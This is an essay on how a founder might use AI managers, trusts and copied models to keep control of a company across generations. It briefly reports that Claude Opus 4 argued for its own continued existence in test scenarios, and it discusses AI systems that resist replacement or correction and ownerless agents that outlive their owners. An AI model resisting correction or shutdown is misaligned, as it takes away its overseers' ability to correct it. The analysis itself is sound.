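The chance of the rule surviving five centuries would be only about 8 per cent. If each handover were 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance would be about 95 per cent after one century and 78 per cent after five. Nobody knows how reliable the handovers would be, but Patell and Guest expect the rule to be extremely hard to implement, because developers cannot yet make even one generation of models refuse reliably.

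Testing each new model against the stored original, instead of its predecessor, would stop small changes from accumulating. But the original would become outdated. By the fiftieth handover, it would be a century old and might be testing a far more capable system, whose deception it could miss. Finnveden and colleagues suggest improving the systems in small steps, with several testers from the previous generation checking each slightly stronger successor. This keeps the testers competent, but errors could again add up from one handover to the next. The company could use both methods, but after many handovers the errors would be largest and the original would be least able to detect them.

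A rule that survived every handover could cause its own problems. Safety researchers often want to be able to change an AI system's goals to correct mistakes, and Patell and Guest note that their rule would deliberately suppress this ability. The same technique could preserve malicious instructions. Weak evidence already suggests that models may resist replacement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence, especially when its replacement did not share its values. Anthropic reports that the model strongly preferred ethical means but behaved in worrying ways when the scenario left it no other option. An AI manager that defended the founder's instructions in this way might also resist a correction she would have wanted.

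The founder's heirs could be a bigger threat to her instructions than any technical fault. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A great-grandson who wanted to carry weapons might need only the weights and a competent engineer. To prevent this, the founder would have to keep the weights out of his hands, which would depend on the trust that owns them.

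The trust must also pay for each new generation of computers. Suppose that the company's computers cost $100 million and wear out every five years. If computing became six times cheaper each decade, equally powerful replacements would cost about $41 million after five years and $17 million after ten. If prices kept falling at that rate, all future replacements would cost only $69 million in total, not counting electricity and buildings. Running the founder's original managers indefinitely would therefore be fairly cheap. But if rivals spent $100 million on new computers every five years, the company would have to spend about as much to keep up with them for as long as it stayed in business.

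The trust's claim on capital may therefore be the most durable part of the arrangement. Shares do not wear out as processors do, and a trust that owned shares in many companies could keep buying new models even if the freight business failed. The arrangement could also survive an interruption that would break up an ordinary management team. If the heirs sold every computer, the trust could restart the stored managers decades later, if someone had kept the weights readable and there was still money to run them.

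## How AI assets are inherited, and what happens when an AI is the trustee

The founder's AI managers can stay in charge after her death only if someone owns the weights, the computers and the company, and leaves the managers in place. Inheritance law determines who that owner is, and it treats some AI assets very differently from others. *A Right to Be Left Dead* explains that what happens to a legal interest at death varies greatly with its category. Property usually passes to the heirs, while rights that protect a person's dignity usually end.

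### What the heirs receive

Shares in the freight company are the simplest case. They are property, so the founder can leave them to almost anyone. Her death doesn't end the company, which keeps its contracts, bank accounts, customer data and any computers it owns. Computers that she owned personally, like her furniture, pass under her will.

An AI model's weights are harder to inherit than the disk that stores them, because the heirs also need a legal right to stop other people from using copies. US copyright law requires a human author, so it may not protect numbers produced by an automatic training process. Trade secret law probably does protect them, and it sets no time limit. A family could in principle keep exclusive use of its weights for centuries, as long as nobody published them.

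Accounts and licences are the least secure AI assets to inherit. A subscription to an AI service is a contract that the customer commonly cannot transfer. An assistant that had spent ten years learning the founder's habits through her personal account could therefore be lost when the account closes. Anyone hoping to train an AI system on her emails may also be unable to get them. Under a uniform law that most US states have adopted, an executor can generally read a dead person's messages only if that person agreed to it while alive.

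The founder can avoid most of these problems by putting everything in the company's name. Her death then has little effect on the company's dealings with its suppliers, and whoever gets the shares gets control of everything the company holds. But if she leaves the shares directly to three children, each of them can sell their portion.

### Who enforces a trust

A trust keeps the shares in one block. The person who creates it, the settlor, hands property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must manage it for other people, the beneficiaries, on the settlor's terms. The founder might give her shares to a trust company, which would vote at shareholders' meetings, collect the dividends and pay the allowances. Her children could not sell the shares because they would not own them. With the right clause in the trust, the children's creditors could not seize the shares either.

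*The New Direction of American Trust Law* describes a central tension in trust law between the rights of the settlor and those of the beneficiaries. The settlor writes the terms of the trust, but after she dies the beneficiaries have to enforce them. If the trustee steals from the trust or neglects it, the beneficiaries can ask a court to order the trustee to repay the money or to appoint a new one. A charitable trust has no particular beneficiaries, so a public official, usually the state's attorney general, enforces it instead.

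This gives the living some influence over a dead person's terms, because beneficiaries rarely sue to enforce a term they dislike. Suppose the trustee lets the company carry weapons, against the founder's instructions, and the beneficiaries' allowances double. Only the beneficiaries are entitled to complain, unless the founder named somebody else to enforce the trust.

According to Sitkoff (2024), American law gives owners more control over their property after death than any other modern legal system. An owner can, for example, leave her blood relations nothing. The law still protects her spouse and her creditors, and a few old rules limit the conditions she can place on what she leaves. Sitkoff calls the rule against perpetuities the most venerable of these.

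### A gift to someone born after 2150

The rule against perpetuities voids an interest in property unless it must vest, if it ever does, no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the interest was created. An interest vests, roughly, when it becomes the settled right of an identifiable person.

Suppose the founder dies in 2040 and leaves a block of shares "to my first descendant born after 2150". To save the gift, her lawyers must find somebody alive in 2040 whose lifetime, plus 21 years, is certain to cover the moment when the gift vests or fails. They might try her youngest grandchild, who is one. If he lives to 2145, the deadline is 2166, and a descendant born in 2151 would be in time. But he might die in 2050, which would make the deadline 2071, almost eighty years before anybody could qualify. Everyone else alive in 2040 might also die too early, so the gift is void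 from the start, even though a descendant might have been born in time.

A gift "to my first grandchild to reach the age of 21" is valid because, leaving aside pregnancies and frozen embryos, every grandchild must be born during the lifetime of one of the founder's children. Each grandchild will therefore turn 21, or die younger, within 21 years of the death of the founder's last surviving child.

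The rule limits how long a trust can last only indirectly. A trust that pays each generation in turn has to give rights to people who do not yet exist, and the rule prevents it from doing this forever. If the youngest person alive at the start lives to 90, such a trust can last about 111 years.

Sensible wills failed because judges applied the rule to absurd possibilities, such as an eighty-year-old woman having another child. Waggoner (2014), who led the American Law Institute's work on this part of the law and wants to limit control by the dead, still calls the old rule deeply flawed in *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts*. Many states softened it. Under a uniform statute of 1986, an interest also survives if it actually vests within 90 years. The founder's gift would still fail as she wrote it, because it would not vest by 2130, 90 years after 2040.

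### Trusts without an end

Other states went much further. According to Hirsch's review for Jotwell, most states have now abolished the rule or weakened it. Some let a trust last for ever, while others only lengthened the permitted period. South Dakota ended the rule in 1983. Nevada allows a trust to last 365 years, and Florida allows 1,000. A trust in any of the three could hold shares for a descendant born in 2151.

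Tax explains much of the change. In 1986 Congress strengthened a tax on transfers that skip a generation, but it exempted a fixed amount for each settlor and set no limit on how long a trust could shelter that amount. A trust that never ended could therefore keep the money free of the tax at every later death. States then competed for the fees from managing such trusts. Cronan calls perpetual trusts a rapidly growing and vastly underreported problem.

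The American Law Institute was thinking of trusts that run for many generations when it called this movement ill advised in 2010. Such trusts become awkward as the family grows. If each descendant has two children, the tenth generation, about 300 years on, has 1,024 members. With three children each, it has 59,049. The founder can know nothing about these people, and they would be strangers to one another, yet the trustee would have to treat them all under terms the founder wrote with her own children in mind.

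In *Which the Deader Hand*, Shepard defends the repeals against the Institute. He argues that the rule arose to deal with problems such as property that nobody could sell, and that the law has since solved most of them by other means. He compares the rule to a medieval barber's amputation saw and wants more precise remedies for the problems that remain.

His argument works well for an ordinary dynasty trust. A modern trustee can normally sell what the trust holds and buy something else, so the trust does not tie up any particular farm or factory. The argument works less well for the founder's trust, because her terms forbid selling the company. It also doesn't address the objection to one family staying rich for centuries, since a family can do that with any mixture of assets.

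### Bending old instructions

Instructions to keep a business forever have failed before. The newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer died in 1911, and his will forbade his trustees to sell the company that published the New York *World*. By 1931 the paper was losing so much money that the trustees asked a New York court to let them sell. The court agreed because it thought Pulitzer's main purpose had been to provide for his family.

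The trustees, including Pulitzer's sons, brought that case themselves. Catanzaro fears that AI will make a dead person's control harder to undo. Large language models, combined with the personal data that companies already collect, could keep acting on that person's intentions. He argues that the states did not foresee this when they loosened their rules, and that property might become impossible to sell while wealth became concentrated in fewer hands. He calls the result a "Necrocracy", or rule by the dead, and wants the states to reconsider the repeals. The Florida Bar Business Law Section's *New Article*, a short notice of his work, identifies AI trustees as the means.

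Human trustees may give way because relatives complain or sue, or because later trustees never met the settlor. An AI trustee that had learned from the founder's records might keep deciding as she would have. It might also enforce terms that no living person cares about, such as a ban on weapons that her descendants would gladly drop.

Some American estate lawyers already discuss a "settlor-trained AI trustee", the term used in *Legacy Planning Once Removed*, a podcast from the law firm McGuireWoods. The settlor would train a model on her own data so that it answered questions about the trust much as she would have. *The Fifth Inheritance*, from FFI Practitioner, describes a milder version in which later generations consult a system trained on the founder's emails, speeches and board discussions. This system would have no legal power, but an heir might find it hard to go against advice that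 sounds like his grandmother's.

Jeffrey Pennell and Reid Kress Weisbord give a reason to doubt that a rigid trustee could preserve a settlor's control for long. In *Trust Alteration and the Dead Hand Paradox*, they observe that the more specific a settlor's restrictions are, the less durable they tend to be, because circumstances change and precise instructions become harmful or impossible to follow. For example, an instruction never to sell a freight company becomes foolish if freight companies become obsolete. A general instruction to use the wealth to support the settlor's descendants could be followed in almost any circumstances, but it controls very little.

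A trained model might let the founder avoid this choice. She could leave the vague instruction and let the model fill in the details, so there would be no list to go out of date. Such a trustee would be more durable than one that followed the letter of her will, but it would serve her only if its values did not drift as it learned.

Courts could overrule either kind. A judge can usually change the terms of a trust when unforeseen circumstances would defeat its purpose. The beneficiaries can often end a trust early if they all agree, unless this would frustrate an important purpose of the settlor, a restriction that dates from an 1889 Massachusetts case. If Pulitzer's trustee had been an AI that did not petition the court, his children could have done so themselves.

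Judges have even more freedom to rewrite charitable trusts. As Hirsch explains, the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute, presumes that a charitable donor had a general wish to do good. For the first 21 years, evidence of narrower wishes can rebut this presumption. After that the presumption is conclusive, so even an AI system's perfect record of what the donor wanted could not rebut it.

### Can an AI be a trustee?

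An AI system cannot be a trustee under present law, because a trustee owns the trust's property. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, notes that the law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, which cannot own or transfer assets in their own right. Legal scholars disagree about whether this should change. *Trust Law and AI* (2024), a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, argues that AI should be able to act as the trustee of an express trust (one that somebody sets up deliberately). Brown (2025) disagrees, arguing that a trustee's duties require human discretion and judgement and that AI should be limited to operational work.

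A human trustee can hold the office while software makes the decisions, so the question of title may matter less than it seems. Trustees in most US states may delegate investment to an agent if they take care in choosing, instructing and monitoring the agent. Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, asks whether delegating to an algorithm can meet these standards. If it can, the human trustee must still monitor the algorithm, and the beneficiaries can sue the trustee for failing to do so.

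FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* describes a trust that lacks even this protection. It is a directed trust, in which a separate "director" makes the investment decisions and the trustee carries them out. In many jurisdictions, the director need not be a fiduciary (someone with a strict legal duty to act in the beneficiaries' interest), and the trustee is not liable for following the director's instructions. The trust is also silent, so nobody has to tell the beneficiaries about it. The director then installs an AI system that moves the family's money without a person reviewing each decision.

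According to FFI Practitioner, this whole arrangement is lawful today in several jurisdictions. If the system loses the family's money, the trustee can say it followed the director's orders, and the director may owe the family nothing. The beneficiaries could still go to court, as Pulitzer's children might have done, but only if they found out the trust existed. The arrangement is probably the closest present law comes to the trustee Catanzaro fears. Its weak point is the director, since each new director could switch the system off or replace it.

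Partners at McGuireWoods list estate tax and protection from creditors among the problems that a settlor-trained AI trustee raises. A settlor usually has to give up control of property to protect it from estate tax and creditors. If a model that imitates her runs the trust, a tax authority or a creditor could argue that she never gave up control.

### Trusts for AI companions

Some owners may want to provide for the AI system itself, as people have done for their pets. Cheong recalls that the American businesswoman Leona Helmsley left $12 million for the care of her Maltese dog, Trouble, and that a judge reduced it to $2 million. The money was put in a trust, but the dog could not sue if the trustee spent it on himself.

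Under the classical doctrine, every trust needs identifiable beneficiaries with standing (the right to bring a case). Crawford thinks this requirement had a practical purpose, which was to make sure that someone with a legal claim was watching the trustee, though many lawyers have tried to find a deep theory of human welfare behind it. Modern law has dropped the requirement for trusts for animals, frozen human remains and various other purposes, and she thinks it has probably done so for AI companions too.

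For a pet trust, the settlor or a court can usually appoint someone to enforce the terms, and the trust ends when the animal dies. An AI companion could keep running indefinitely, so somebody would have to find new enforcers for as long as the money lasted. After a century, the enforcer would be protecting a system chosen by an owner whom nobody alive remembered. The trustee would also have to decide whether maintaining the companion meant only running the original model on new computers, or could include replacing it with a much better model that had the same name and memories.

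Another problem is that a trust can hold far more money than the AI needs. Suppose an owner leaves $50 million to maintain an AI companion that costs $20,000 a year to run. At a return of 3 per cent after inflation, the trust earns $1.5 million a year, and nearly all of it accumulates under the trustee's control. Crawford expects such trusts to concentrate discretion in trustees. She would impose stricter duties and more oversight on trustees, and would limit how long the trusts last and how much they can hold.

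People might also give an AI companion work to do. Cheong imagines a novelist, Brad, who wants Amer, his AI companion of many years, to look after his adopted son when Brad dies. Cheong thinks present law would probably let Brad pay the manufacturer to keep Amer running for as long as the boy lives. Brad might also let Amer approve the boy's expenses until he grows up.

Letting Amer manage Brad's copyrights or run his charity would go further, because Amer would then make independent economic judgements. Cheong imagines a thousand such companions pooling their inheritances to buy an island or move a market. The law could forbid AI companions to own anything, but Cheong warns that the line between managing someone else's property and owning property can disappear quickly in practice.

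### Agents that nobody owns

Under every arrangement described so far, a court can still give orders to a person or company. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers AI agents that might outlive everyone responsible for them. These agents run on blockchains, which are shared records that thousands of computers keep without a central operator. An agent can hold digital money in its own wallet, earn more by trading or selling analysis, and spend it on the computing it needs.

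The owner controls the agent through a key, which works like a very long password. If she dies without passing it on, the agent keeps trading, and nothing on the blockchain shows that she has died. Some agents generate their own keys inside sealed hardware, so that even the person who launched them cannot take the keys out.

Such an agent would stop when it ran out of money, but it could start again decades later if anyone topped up its wallet. An agent with $50,000 that spent $20 a day could run for almost seven years without earning anything.

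Parts of this already exist. Since 2024, a project called Spore.fun has run agents that hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue digital tokens to raise money and create successor agents. Some lines have survived in the market and others have died out. Two technical proposals date from 2025. ERC-8004 gives agents a lasting identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain, and ERC-7878 lets the owner of digital tokens record a will leaving them to an heir.

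The rest of the work is design fiction, which presents an imaginary object as if it came from the future. Its centrepiece is an invented technical standard, dated 20 February 2035, that would require every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. The official register of deaths it relies on and the large population of ownerless agents it responds to are also invented. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) is similarly speculative. It imagines an "agentic will" that launches a new agent once witnesses have confirmed a death, and its website lets visitors draft such a will and watch a rehearsal.

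Such agents depend on people for computing power, a model and customers, so Hu and Fangting overstate the case when they write that nobody can shut them down. As they acknowledge, issuers of some digital currencies can freeze funds, and other services can refuse to deal with an agent. Stopping a program on the blockchain itself is much harder. Halting a rogue one called The DAO in 2016 took a disputed split of the entire Ethereum network.

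An ownerless agent would be a poor way to keep a family in power. Without the key, the founder's heirs could not reach the money. The agent's behaviour would also drift as its memory grew and newer models replaced the old, with nobody to correct it. Hu and Fangting expect whatever keeps the agent solvent to survive and its owner's purposes to fade. They report that Spore.fun's agents diverged in ideology through exposure to social media alone. The founder's ban on weapons would last only as long as it was profitable.

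### Companies without members, and the new state laws

A software agent on a blockchain can control digital coins, but it cannot sign a lease or sue a customer. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that software could gain most of these powers, without having legal rights of its own, by controlling an ordinary limited liability company, which is a legal person. A founder sets up the company and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software decides. The founder then gives the company some property and resigns, leaving it with no members.

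However, many statutes dissolve a company that stays without members for too long. The limit is 90 days in a widely used model act. Bayern thinks that an operating agreement can override this in some states. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, rejects his reading of the statutes. Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, accepts it and is alarmed by the consequences, because criminals could use companies that have no human controller to punish. Two companies that owned each other might avoid the dispute, since each would have a member.

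State legislators have begun to rule out the more direct route of making the AI system itself a legal person. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) reports that legislators have introduced bills to do this in 12 states since 2022, and that those in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have become law. Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2. According to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), the Tennessee law excludes AI systems from the state's definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person".

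Liability is one motive for such bills. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), Cody Maynard, who sponsored a similar bill in Oklahoma, says AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He wants to stop companies from blaming a self-driving car's software for a crash. His bill passed the state's House 94 to 2 in March 2026.

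None of these laws and bills has an expiry date or requires a later review, as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) points out. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, has challenged Utah's law, and the case was still before the courts in June 2026.

Alexander and Caviola think the bans are premature. They argue that an AI system that owned property would have something to lose, so fines might deter it from breaking the law, much as they deter companies. They concede that it might also use its rights to accumulate wealth and political power in ways that harm everyone else. They also note that the bans do not settle whether something that is not a person can run a corporation.

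That omission matters more to the founder than the bans themselves, because her AI managers need to run the company, not own anything. An Ohio bill, which had not become law by September 2026, comes closer to stopping her. According to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, it would bar AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives. She could still try to satisfy it by having her human board sign whatever the systems recommended.

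## How copying and pooled learning could carry one owner into many industries

A trust can keep ownership of the freight company undivided for centuries, but the family will then own only a freight company. To gain a large share of the economy, the family would have to repeat its success in other industries, and good companies seldom manage that. Some companies stay far more efficient than their competitors for a long time, and the writer Gwern Branwen asks in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why one of the best has not copied itself into every market and become the ancestor of all businesses.

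Branwen answers that nobody can copy a company. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and bankruptcy removes the worst of them, but they don't replicate well because they are made of people. A bacterium divides into two nearly identical cells, whereas a large company that sets up a new division fills it with different people, who may lack whatever made the parent successful. Many companies even fail to stay the same from one decade to the next, and grow sluggish despite efforts to preserve their culture.

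If AI systems did all of the company's work, the founder's heirs could avoid this problem by copying the systems' weights, and with them the company's managers, habits and knowledge of the trade.

### What a fully automated firm could do

Dwarkesh Patel quotes Branwen's question in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines a firm staffed and managed entirely by AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. The firm could copy, merge, scale, distil and evolve these systems. He is only 25 per cent sure that such firms would work roughly this way.

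Copying lets the firm train one excellent AI manager and run copies of it in a thousand places. Because the copies share the cost of training, the firm can teach each one far more than a person could learn. It can also copy whole teams that work well together. Patel gives the example of Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee some 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers. Patel thinks these copies would all work for the company's profit, whereas human managers may also pursue their own interests.

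The founder's company would need to pool its copies' learning through merging, in which a central system would absorb what every copy had learned. Copies in every depot could then learn from a mistake made in one. Tesla already does something like this with its driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. Patel expects later systems to share knowledge more efficiently, through written summaries, direct exchange of internal signals or precise changes to the weights. As long as the weights of released models stay fixed, a business that wants its copies to learn from one another must pass notes between them or pay for more training.

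Scaling means that filling a job costs only the computing it uses. Most jobs would become cheap, and the firm could spend heavily on the few decisions that benefit from more thought. This spending would favour owners with large budgets. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running its AI chief executive.

The firm could make cheap specialists by distillation, which means training smaller models to imitate a larger one. Patel expects these specialists to differ more in skill than in factual knowledge, because facts take up little space. He says Llama-7B, a small published model, already contains more knowledge of both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has. A freight company entering the plumbing trade would therefore get the textbook knowledge almost free and would lack only the experience.

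Finally, the firm could evolve by giving a hundred copies of its best manager $100 million each, sending them into a hundred industries, closing the failures and copying whatever worked.

But merging and evolving can interfere with each other. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* points out that things that copy themselves can compete without evolving. A trait spreads only if it gives those that have it an advantage over those that lack it. If every depot adopted every new idea on the same day, no depot would do better than another, and nobody could tell which ideas had helped. To find out, the company would have to keep some copies separate for a while and give up part of the benefit of pooling.

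Evolution could also undo the founder's wishes. Suppose the company copies whichever managers earn the most. If carrying weapons pays well, managers who interpret her ban on it loosely will multiply, even if nobody decides to drop the ban.

### Why firms stop growing

A firm that could copy itself into every industry might still prefer to pay other companies for some of the work. Patel and Branwen both draw on the economist Ronald Coase, whose theory explains why firms exist and what limits their size. Buying from another company has costs beyond the price, because the buyer must find a supplier, negotiate, check the work and protect its own secrets. A firm avoids these costs by doing the job itself, but then it has to coordinate its own staff. It grows until coordinating one more activity costs as much as buying it from outside.

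Suppose the freight company spends $100,000 a year on finding and supervising an outside contractor for each depot. Managing the first depot itself costs $60,000 a year, and each further depot costs $10,000 more than the last because head office becomes overstretched. The fifth depot costs as much to manage as a contractor would, so the company stops at five. If AI managers halve the cost of internal coordination, the company doesn't break even until the fifteenth depot.

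But AI could also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders, since software can search for suppliers, negotiate and check invoices. If the cost of using a contractor also halved, to $50,000, the company would stop at five depots again. On this account, firms grow only if AI cuts the cost of internal coordination by more than the cost of using the market.

Patel expects it will. Exact copies could share their internal signals with almost no misunderstanding, while separate companies would still have reasons to hide things from each other. This is plausible, but nobody has yet observed a firm like this. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) treats the structure of firms in a world of very capable AI as an open question.

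### What ten times the experience is worth

Pooled learning could also make the company cheaper than its competitors. A common way to describe learning is that cost falls by the same percentage each time total experience doubles. If *c*₁ is the cost of the first delivery and *X* is the number of deliveries so far, the cost of the next one is

*c*(*X*) = *c*₁*X*⁻ᵇ.

If each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 20 per cent, then 2⁻ᵇ = 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. Ten times the experience then multiplies the cost by 10⁻ᵇ, or about 0.48. An owner who combined the experience of ten equal companies could therefore deliver a parcel for about 48 per cent of what each would pay alone.

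That figure overstates the advantage, because learning has little effect on the price of fuel or lorries. If only 30 per cent of a delivery's cost falls with experience, ten times the experience cuts the total cost by about 16 per cent, which is still a large advantage in a business with thin profit margins.

Competitors can also catch up. Under the original formula, a company that has made 1 million deliveries has costs about 110 per cent higher than one that has made 10 million. If each then makes another 10 million, the gap shrinks to about 21 per cent. The leader keeps its full advantage only if it continues to make ten times as many deliveries as its competitor.

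### When experience carries over

The formula assumes that all experience is relevant, which is doubtful when a company enters a new industry. Suppose the freight company has ten times as much experience as the leading warehouse operator, but all of it in freight. If a tenth of what it has learned applies to warehouses, its costs start level with that operator's. If half applies, they start about 40 per cent lower. If only a fiftieth applies, they start about 68 per cent higher, and the company will need a lot of money to survive its first years.

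How much of the pooled learning carries over will depend on the industry. Negotiating contracts, forecasting demand and writing software are much the same work almost everywhere. Road accident records would help to price cargo insurance but would not help a dentist, whose skill depends on experience with teeth and with returning patients. Industries closest to the original business should therefore be the easiest to enter, and an owner might spread from freight to warehouses and then to shops without becoming good at medicine.

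Incumbents also have data of their own. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, observe that a hospital company can adapt a general AI model using its treatment records, and a manufacturer can use its records of machines and product quality. Patel similarly expects such specialised knowledge to become a firm's main protection once anyone can copy skilled labour. He notes that General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers but could not get Tesla's driving model or the data behind it without stealing them. Incumbents' specialised knowledge would therefore keep the founder out of their industries, just as her own protected her freight business.

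One way around this is to buy the incumbents. Privacy rules may even encourage such purchases, because barring firms from passing data to each other gives them a reason to merge, as Korinek and Vipra explain.

### Data as a defence

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model a form of pooled learning that already exists, in which two firms improve their products by learning from customers. Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users from learning about one user. Google Maps uses every driver's movements to predict traffic for all drivers. A Nest thermostat learns the habits of one household, which makes that household reluctant to switch but does little for other households. Only learning across users would help the founder's company win customers it has never served.

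In the simplest form of the model, a firm that wins the market in one period has more data in the next, so it keeps winning. The winner need not be the firm that starts with more data. Learning eventually stops adding value, and the outcome then depends on how good each product can become.

Suppose the founder's delivery service is worth $10 to a customer before it learns anything and up to $15 once it has learned all it can. A newcomer with better software starts at $12 and can reach $16. At first, the newcomer's service is worth $3 less to a customer than the founder's fully trained one. But if the newcomer can afford to sell below cost while it learns, it may win the customers and keep them.

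In the same model, competition limits what the winner can earn. After both companies have learned everything they can, the newcomer gains only $1 per delivery, the difference between $16 and $15, because the founder's company would win back its customers if the newcomer charged more. A dynasty's profits would therefore depend on its lead over the next-best company, and an excellent service that rivals could easily match would earn it very little.

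Hagiu and Wright (2021) conclude in *Is knowledge power?* that data-enabled learning does not guarantee lasting barriers against rivals. In a companion article, *Data-enabled learning*, they add that it does not always create network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. When it does, the effects are usually weaker than those of products like telephone networks, and less likely to lock customers in. They mention other research on firms that reuse data to enter connected markets, but their own model covers only one market.

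### Concentration among AI developers

A developer of general AI models is better placed than a freight company to enter many industries. According to Korinek and Vipra, the developer pays a great deal to train a model, much less to adapt it to each use, and very little each time someone uses it. The computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. The same model can check computer code, plan holidays and give health advice, so the developer can recover its training costs from many industries at once. If models could eventually do all cognitive work and control machines, the market for them would be the entire economy, though Korinek and Vipra call this prospect speculative.

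They see several pressures towards concentration. Training costs are rising fast, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. The market is growing too, and they do not know which will grow faster. User data helps to improve models but is not the main source of progress. The developer with the best internal models may also be able to use them to build the next model sooner, creating an "intelligence feedback loop". If progress does not become harder too quickly, that developer could move further ahead with every generation.

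The companies also own parts of one another. In late 2024 Korinek and Vipra listed Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia as investors in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon as investors in Anthropic. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so it held a stake in a competitor. Microsoft was developing models that competed with OpenAI's while supplying the computers OpenAI depended on. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of another developer, Inflection AI, and agreed to pay the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra note that such a deal may be a takeover in disguise.

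There was less sign at that time of developers taking over other industries. Google and Microsoft built AI into their own office software. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to companies including the bank Morgan Stanley and the language-teaching company Duolingo, which gave them an advantage over their competitors. OpenAI supplied these companies but did not try to enter banking or language teaching itself. A developer might later enter a customer's industry if it found it could do the same work better.

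### How long a lead lasts

A developer would need a lasting lead to dominate other industries, and leads have been brief. Korinek and Vipra first described the market in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had models ranked above the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no later model has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. However, a developer can stay in the lead for longer than any one of its models by replacing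 its own leading model with a better one.

Published weights make imitation easier still. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best models with published weights to the best models with private weights. Since January 2026, the open models had lagged by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, according to Epoch AI's data.

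The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, open models would be seven or eight months behind.

Even then, a competing freight company could run managers as capable as the founder's within a year. She could not count on having a better general model for long, so she would have to rely on her company's data, its customers and the number of copies it could afford. A lead in customers may last longer than a lead in model quality. Korinek and Vipra found OpenAI still well ahead in users and revenue in late 2024, when its competitors' models were almost as good, partly because people tend to stay with a service they know. A few months' lead could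 also become much more valuable if the intelligence feedback loop grew strong enough for developers to make several years' progress in that time.

### Why one giant firm might plan badly

Patel doubts that the first firm to automate everything would necessarily absorb the whole economy. He bases this on Branwen's view that any internal plan needs an outside test.

A 2018 DeepMind experiment that Branwen describes shows why. Researchers trained AI players in a team game of capture the flag. During a match, each player learned from the points it scored. Points gave it frequent feedback, but a player could collect them and still make its team lose. So the researchers also compared a population of 30 players by their match wins and replaced the weaker ones with altered versions of the stronger. Match wins gave slower feedback, but a player could not win by collecting useless points.

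Companies work similarly. The founder's managers might judge themselves by how many lorries arrive on time, and could improve that figure by sending lorries out early and half-empty. Profit would eventually reveal the mistake, because customers would not pay enough to cover the wasted fuel. But if one firm owned the lorries, the refineries and the shops, it would set most of these prices itself. With no competitor left to show that the work could cost less, the firm could plan badly for years without finding out.

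Better computers partly answer this objection. Soviet planners lacked the computing power to calculate an efficient plan for a whole economy, but Branwen notes that large companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables. Patel also expects much larger firms than today's. He suggests they might imitate the market internally by giving more money and computing power to the departments that perform best. Such a firm would still have to decide what counts as performing well.

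The objection is also weaker against one giant owner than against one giant firm. The founder's trust could own two hundred separate companies in different industries, all run by copies of the same managers, and let any of them fail. Each would still have to make a profit in competition with companies that have other owners. The trust could share the managers' general skills across all of them while keeping the outside test that Branwen considers necessary.

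That test can be slow. Branwen observes that a large company such as the American retailer Sears may take decades to fail, and a rich parent company can keep a failing business running for longer. If the founder's managers planned badly, the trust could cover their losses for a generation before anyone had to admit the mistake, but the money would come from the family's fortune.

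## Why wealth gaps could keep widening once machines do the work

The founder's family gains on everyone else only if its wealth grows faster than theirs, however many companies her trust comes to own. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that large fortunes tend to grow faster than other people's wealth. Without heavy redistribution, he thought, inequality rises from one generation to the next until something like a major war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than the poor. They also earn more on their savings, because they can afford better managers and have access to more kinds of investment. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, larger American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones.

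In their essay of 29 December 2025, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future in which machines can do all the work.

### Hammers and hands

They disagree with Piketty about what happened in the past as capital accumulated. A worker has little use for a third hammer. As hammers become plentiful, each one earns its owner less, while workers who can use them can charge more. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income in this way.

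A small model shows how strong the effect can be. Let *K* be the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and *Y* total output, with

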